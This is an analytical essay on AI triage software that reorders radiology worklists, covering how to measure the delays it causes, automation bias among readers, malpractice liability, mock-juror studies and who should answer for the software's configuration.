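A single hospital will learn little from comparing average waits before and after installation. In the one-radiologist example, a missed case waited 8.4 minutes longer, but reporting times vary widely, with a standard deviation of 143 minutes among the visibly flagged scans in the Rochester trial. With that much variation, detecting an 8.4-minute delay would take about 4,500 missed cases in each period. Software as sensitive as the Veterans Affairs product would miss about 66 bleeds a year at the hospital with 10,000 head CTs a year, so each period would have to last almost 70 years.

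A more practical measure is the delay caused by overtaking. For every unflagged scan, the hospital can list the flagged scans that arrived later but were read first, and add up their reading times. If three such scans take ten minutes each, the delay is about 30 minutes with one radiologist, or about ten with three sharing the list. This measure removes most of the random variation because it compares each patient's wait with what it would have been if the same queue had been read in order of arrival. It somewhat overstates the software's effect, since radiologists would have read some of those scans early anyway, for example after a phone call. The hospital could measure the overstatement by turning reordering off on randomly chosen days, provided the queue clears overnight.

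To find out whether delays harmed anyone, doctors would have to review the unflagged emergencies that were delayed most by flagged scans, and judge in each case whether an earlier reading would have changed the treatment. Even an accurate count of delayed minutes doesn't show this.

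## Whether radiologists remain fully responsible when software sets the order

### The claim and who makes it

The usual view is that triage software leaves the radiologist's responsibility unchanged. A physician still reads every examination, and the software gives no diagnosis, only a notification or a new place in the list. The radiologist can also depart from the proposed order, for example by opening an unflagged case first when the emergency department phones about it. If a trainee glanced at each new scan and moved the worrying ones to the top, the senior radiologist would still be responsible for the reports, and it is hard to see why software doing the same job should change that.

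The FDA's decision summary for ContaCT, reproduced by Innolitics, states that "trained radiologists read all images per standard of care", however well the device performs. It also makes stroke doctors who receive an alert responsible for opening the full images before making any decision. The FDA gave the same assurance about unflagged scans in its 2022 letter on stroke alerts. Rad AI, which sells reporting software, writes in *If AI Replaces Radiologists, Who Owns The Outcome?* that AI "does not assume responsibility for what happens next". Del Gaizo and colleagues write that the reading radiologist remained responsible for the final interpretation when the Veterans Affairs service used haemorrhage software.

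Radiologists are divided over who should be legally responsible when AI contributes to a bad outcome. *Radiologist burnout* cites an older survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. The paper does not separate triage from other software. In a debate covered by Radiology Business in *Radiologists debate the merits of AI for work list triage*, Manoj Tanwar and Sandeep Bodduluri of the University of Alabama at Birmingham wrote that triage systems raise "complex questions about liability and responsibility".

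The official wording specifies who reads each scan but not when, and a patient can be harmed if that person reads it too late.

### A bleed read an hour late

Suppose a 70-year-old who takes a blood thinner has a head CT at 7 pm, ordered as routine because of a headache. The scan shows a small bleed, which the software misses. If scans were read in order of arrival, the only radiologist on duty would open it at 7.40. But the software flags six other scans, which move ahead of it and take ten minutes each to read. The radiologist opens the head CT at 8.40, sees the bleed and phones the doctor at once, but by then the bleed has grown.

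The radiologist could be responsible for what the report says, for the order in which the scans were read, or for paying damages if the extra hour caused the injury. In this case, being responsible for one of these does not mean being responsible for the others. The radiologist remains fully responsible for the interpretation. The report is correct, and the radiologist answers for it. If the radiologist had overlooked the bleed at 8.40, that would have been the radiologist's error too, since the software never offered a diagnosis to rely on.

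This assumes that a radiologist reads an unflagged scan as carefully as any other. A European Society of Radiology subcommittee accepts in *Inequity in imaging* that incorrect AI results cause radiologists to make incorrect decisions. If radiologists look less closely because a scan has no flag, the patient in the example waits longer and then gets a worse reading.

### Does a missing flag change how people read?

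Most experiments on this used detection software, which marks suspicious spots on the image or suggests a score. One of the most recent, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. They read mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with commercial detection software. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the final set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the software failed to mark. On those 14, median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. The readers' eyes also settled on slightly fewer places per second (0.44 instead of 0.47) and stayed there for slightly less time.

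False marks did much less harm. On the 14 cases where the software marked something harmless, specificity was 39% with the software and 21% without it. Readers can look at a mark and reject it, but they have nothing to check when a mark is missing. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which Paola Clauser warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to good software may overlook a change in its performance.

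The size of the drop probably doesn't carry over to ordinary work. The software was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in a clinic, and every reader did the unaided round first. But *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found a smaller effect in the same direction with 758 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. With detection software, the readers' sensitivity fell from 84% to 78% and their specificity rose from 67% to 85%, so they flagged 23 fewer cancers and raised 69 fewer false alarms.

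An earlier experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, shows that wrong advice can sharply reduce radiologists' accuracy when they trust its source. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists scored 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms scored correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers. There was no actual AI system, so the study measured how people respond to advice labeled as AI.

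Other work, by contrast, suggests that radiologists don't simply defer to software. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that access to the predictions did not improve their performance on average. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader's odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from AI rather than a human. Radiologists seem to readily dispute an opinion they can see, which is somewhat reassuring about false alarms but much less so about missed cases.

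### Evidence from triage devices

A triage flag applies to the whole scan, and a missing flag may only mean that the software never analysed the scan. Radiologists might therefore rely on triage flags less than on detection marks. Three studies of haemorrhage and lung-clot software in daily use are relevant, but none settles the question.

*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) compared radiologists' readings of 3,716 head CTs without triage alerts and 6,238 with them at an Alabama hospital. Sensitivity was 98.6% without the alerts and 98.9% with them. Specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3%, which means that false reports of a bleed rose from about two to about seven per 1,000 scans without one. The abstract also says that positive predictive value rose to 99.7%, but this doesn't fit the lower specificity and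 is probably a typing error. Turnaround time rose by less than three minutes, which could easily be chance.

The steady sensitivity is only limited reassurance because the study could easily have missed the relevant error. A panel reviewed every scan on which the report and the software disagreed, but only a subset of the rest. If the software missed a bleed and the radiologist, reassured by its result, missed it too, the two agreed, and the panel would have found the error only if the scan was in that subset.

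The fall in specificity is easier to interpret. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* (2026), AI assistance also lowered readers' specificity, while raising their sensitivity for critical abnormalities. A flag seems to make people more likely to call something abnormal.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* followed a triage device for lung clots across eight sites, with 62,915 scans after the device was in place. Radiologists agreed with 97% of its negative results and 84% of its positive ones. Since about nine in ten of these scans show no clot, high agreement on negatives doesn't by itself show that radiologists were deferring to the software. They reported a clot on 1.6% of all scans although the software had found none. Those made up about 15% of the clots they reported, so radiologists were still looking at unflagged scans.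 The number of unflagged clots they overlooked is unknown.

Radiologists' response to flags changed more. They rejected 30% of the software's positive results in the first year but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have begun checking them less critically. The study also suggests that fear of liability could have pushed them to agree. The share of scans on which they diagnosed a clot barely changed after the rollout (10.1% before, 10.3% after), which is evidence against a large rise in false diagnoses. But individual radiologists differed widely. Five years in, those most inclined to disagree still rejected about half of the flags, while the typical radiologist rejected almost none.

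Surveys give at best a lower bound on how many radiologists scrutinise a scan less thoroughly when software labels it negative, because people tend to under-report habits that make them look careless and may not notice this one. In the Veterans Affairs survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 4 of 65 respondents agreed that they did this, none of them neuroradiologists.

A scan's place in the list might also affect how a radiologist reads it, even with no flag on the screen. Triage concentrates disease at the front of the list and leaves very little at the back. In the study of 758 mammograms, the original screening radiologists, working through an ordinary population, had flagged 34% of the images, with a sensitivity of 64%. The study radiologists, reading the same images in a set full of cancers and without software, flagged 59%, with a sensitivity of 84%. Readers in a study also know that no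 patient depends on their answer, so prevalence can't explain the whole difference. Still, a radiologist who reaches the unflagged scans late in a shift, expecting them to be normal, is in something like the position of the original screeners. *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024) lists as an open question how knowing that software has moved flagged scans forward affects radiologists over the long term, and the question remains open.

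### Who put the scan in that place

The claim that radiologists remain fully responsible is much weaker for the order in which scans are read. People normally answer for what they could know about and control, and the radiologist who opened the head CT at 8.40 could know little about that order and had little control over it.

Viz.ai fixed ContaCT's threshold during development and left the hospital to forward scans to the software. At Geisinger, the hospital's own team chose the threshold. In both cases, someone weighed missed cases against false alarms long before the scan existed. No one can make that choice from accuracy data alone. *Triage with AI*, which modelled a scheme for sparing radiologists the lowest-risk mammograms, compared two cut-offs on the same risk score. A standard formula put the best balance of sensitivity and specificity at 0.2. The other cut-off, 0.05, was the point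 at which the scheme would lose no cancers overall if radiologists found 30% more of the cancers in the mammograms they still read. The FDA's triage class doesn't allow software to remove scans from the queue in this way, but choosing between the two cut-offs involves the same kind of decision about how many missed patients to accept for how much saved work.

Someone also has to decide which findings the software prioritises. In many products, the vendor defines the list. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an alternative in which each site selects from 124 chest X-ray findings, according to how strongly they are associated with cancer and how much work they create. This gives the hospital more control and makes it harder for it to blame the vendor for the result. The hospital also decides staffing, which often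 matters most. With a second radiologist on duty that evening, the head CT would probably have waited only a few minutes, whether or not it was flagged.

The radiologist could still have overruled the list, but would have had to open this unflagged scan to know that it should go first. The list exists because nobody can open every scan at once. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* reports that radiologists at Geisinger were not aware that the software was changing priorities, so their freedom to depart from its order was of little use to them.

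The radiologist remains partly responsible for the order. The request might have mentioned the blood thinner, the worklist might have shown that the scan had been waiting for 90 minutes, or the patient's doctor might have phoned. A radiologist who ignored any of these warnings would share the blame for the delay. If there were no such warnings, only the people who chose the settings and the rota could have prevented the delay.

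In some hospitals the software hardly affects the reading order. In the lung-clot study across eight sites, the device moved flagged scans to the top of the queue, but for the typical radiologist 99.7% of its alerts arrived after the case was open. When an alert did come first, the median lead was 8.8 minutes. For scans with a clot, the average time from ordering the scan to diagnosis rose from 3.2 hours to 3.6. A radiologist who opens a scan before the software finishes is as responsible for the reading order as they would be without it. The same device would shift much more of that responsibility away from radiologists in a hospital with a long queue.

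### Who would pay for the lost hour

In a US malpractice suit, the patient has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The radiologist in the example has a good defence because they read the scan correctly as soon as it came up. The patient might do better to sue the hospital for reordering its list without limiting how long a scan could wait, or for leaving one radiologist to cover the evening.

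The manufacturer is a third possible defendant. A plaintiff could claim that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate, and FDA clearance doesn't generally prevent such claims. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a device that had reached the market through the 510(k) route. But the software in the example missed a bleed, and the manufacturer states on the label that it will miss some. The manufacturer can argue that the product worked as described and that the hospital decided how to use it.

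Proving that the delay caused the harm would be difficult whoever the defendant is. Some bleeds are slow enough that an extra hour makes no difference. If the patient was on a blood thinner, doctors could have reversed the drug an hour sooner, but an expert would still have to persuade a court that this would probably have changed the outcome. The delay could well harm a patient without anyone owing damages.

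No published judgment appears to have dealt with a delay caused by software that reordered a worklist. Published judgments are a poor guide to how often such delays lead to claims. As Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out, most malpractice cases settle out of the public record, and those that reach court take years. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told AJMC (2026) that he expects AI developers to be in a stronger position and better able to "immunize themselves from liability". If he is right, more of the cost will fall on hospitals and radiologists, although the developers often choose the threshold for flagging a scan as urgent.

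### What mock jurors decide

Because there are so few court decisions, researchers have studied hypothetical cases. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues gave each of more than 1,300 members of the public one of several versions of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for the brain bleed.

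The same group then tested whether reading the scan before seeing the software's result helps. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants considered a patient with stroke symptoms whose brain bleed the software had correctly flagged. The radiologist disagreed with the software, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the flag, and in the other both before and after.

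| What the participants read about the missed brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| 2025 study: no software | 56% |
| 2025 study: software missed it too | 50% |
| 2025 study: software missed it too, and participants learned its false omission rate | about 33% |
| 2025 study: software had found it | nearly 75% |
| 2026 study: software had found it, radiologist read once | 75% (106 of 142) |
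| 2026 study: software had found it, radiologist read before and after | 53% (74 of 140) |

Disagreeing with a correct flag therefore hurts the radiologist. The benefit of a second reading is fairly well established for this one scenario, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 11 to 33 percentage points. The six-point gap between using no software and using software that also missed the bleed could be due to chance.

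The false omission rate is the share of negative results that are wrong. Where bleeds are rare, this rate makes the software look better than it is, as it would have in the Veterans Affairs service. A jury that heard only this rate might well forgive a radiologist for missing a bleed that the software also missed. If the jury instead heard the share of all bleeds that the software misses, it might question why anyone was reassured by the absence of a flag. Bernstein argues that error rates correct people's exaggerated faith in AI. They may, but the lawyers' choice of rate matters a good deal.

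In every version of these experiments, the radiologist misread the scan and the participants judged the reading. Nobody has asked mock jurors about a radiologist who identified a bleed correctly but read the scan late, or let them blame a hospital or a manufacturer instead. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an older experiment on treatment advice, with 2,000 US adults. It suggested that doctors who follow AI advice to use a non-standard treatment are safer from lawsuits than many people assume. All of these findings give radiologists a reason to go along with the software, which is a poor incentive for people who are supposed to be able to overrule it.

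In the Veterans Affairs survey, 21 of 65 radiologists felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the software, and five raised legal worries in their comments. One wrote that it could "'frame' me". The software's result sometimes arrived after the radiologist had dictated the report, so the record made it look as if the radiologist had ignored a flag. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the jury studies, warned that the pressure not to disagree with the software leads to extra scans and follow-up, which patients pay for.

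Defensive reading also takes time that other patients on the list need. Bernstein told AJMC, in *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), that each practice will have to weigh the longer reading time against the lower legal risk. In the earlier one-radiologist example, two more minutes on each flagged scan would raise the average wait for everyone from 40 minutes to roughly 50, and the unflagged bleed would be read even later.

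### Giving someone the means to answer for the order

A hospital could make the claim that radiologists remain fully responsible much more accurate by showing them why each case is where it is in the worklist. For a flagged scan, the worklist would show that software moved it. For an unflagged scan, it would show whether the software analysed it, how long it has waited and how many later cases have overtaken it. In the example, a line reading "not flagged, waiting 60 minutes, overtaken by three" might have prompted the radiologist to open the head CT at 8 pm.

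This conflicts with the advice to read a scan before seeing the software's result. If a head CT jumps to the top and the hospital's only head CT software looks for bleeding, the radiologist knows the result before opening the images. Geisinger avoided that by keeping the radiologists unaware, but this also left them unable to question the order. Hiding the preview image and the location of the suspected finding until the radiologist has recorded a first impression is a reasonable compromise, though nobody seems to have tested it in a triage queue.

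Radiologists who can override the list also need the information to do so, and much of it is outside the radiology department. In Melbourne, referring doctors could walk into the reading room. Where they can't, the hospital could give them a phone line or a button for moving a patient up. The hospital should also make clear that a radiologist who departs from the list for a recorded reason has done nothing wrong, because a third of the Veterans Affairs radiologists feared they would be doing something wrong by overriding the software's results.

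A limit on how long scans can wait protects patients nobody phones about. But it doesn't give radiologists more time to read, so if many scans reach the limit on the same evening, someone has to be able to call in another radiologist, which the person reading the scans usually can't do.

The configuration therefore needs a named owner, most naturally a senior radiologist with authority over the reading service. That person would approve the ranking of findings, the waiting limit, and the threshold, or the choice of product if its threshold is fixed. Mastrianni and colleagues recommend simulating a combination of devices before a hospital installs it, and the owner could require this. After installation, the owner would receive the list of unflagged emergencies with the longest waits and could turn reordering off. The owner could also follow Clauser's advice to test the software regularly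 on local cases.

An owner would have to explain to the family of the patient in the example why a routine head CT could wait 100 minutes and why one radiologist was covering the list. The radiologist would be responsible for the report and for any warning that went unheeded. The manufacturer would be responsible for the software performing as labeled.

### Arrival order has no owner either

The best reply to all this is that reading scans in order of arrival also delays urgent patients, and nobody demands that a named person be responsible for those delays. Baltruschat and colleagues note that many institutions still read scans in this order. At the Singapore hospital studied by Sridharan and colleagues, urgent and non-urgent X-rays waited about equally long before the software began sorting them. In the one-radiologist model, returning to arrival order would add far more waiting time for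 correctly flagged patients than it would save for the few the software missed.

The reply is right about the delays. A hospital that keeps reading scans in arrival order when it could do better is also deciding who waits, and a 40-minute wait is just as bad for a patient with a bleed when no algorithm was involved.

Someone still needs to be responsible for the reordered list. Arrival order has the advantage that a patient's wait doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the images, so an error can't send an emergency to the back. When a hospital sorts by suspected urgency, the longest waits fall on patients whose urgency the software missed, and someone has to watch for them. The natural conclusion is that someone should have been responsible for arrival order too. That person should answer for a list on which emergencies routinely wait 40 minutes, and for a decision not to buy triage software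 or hire a second radiologist, as much as for the software's threshold.
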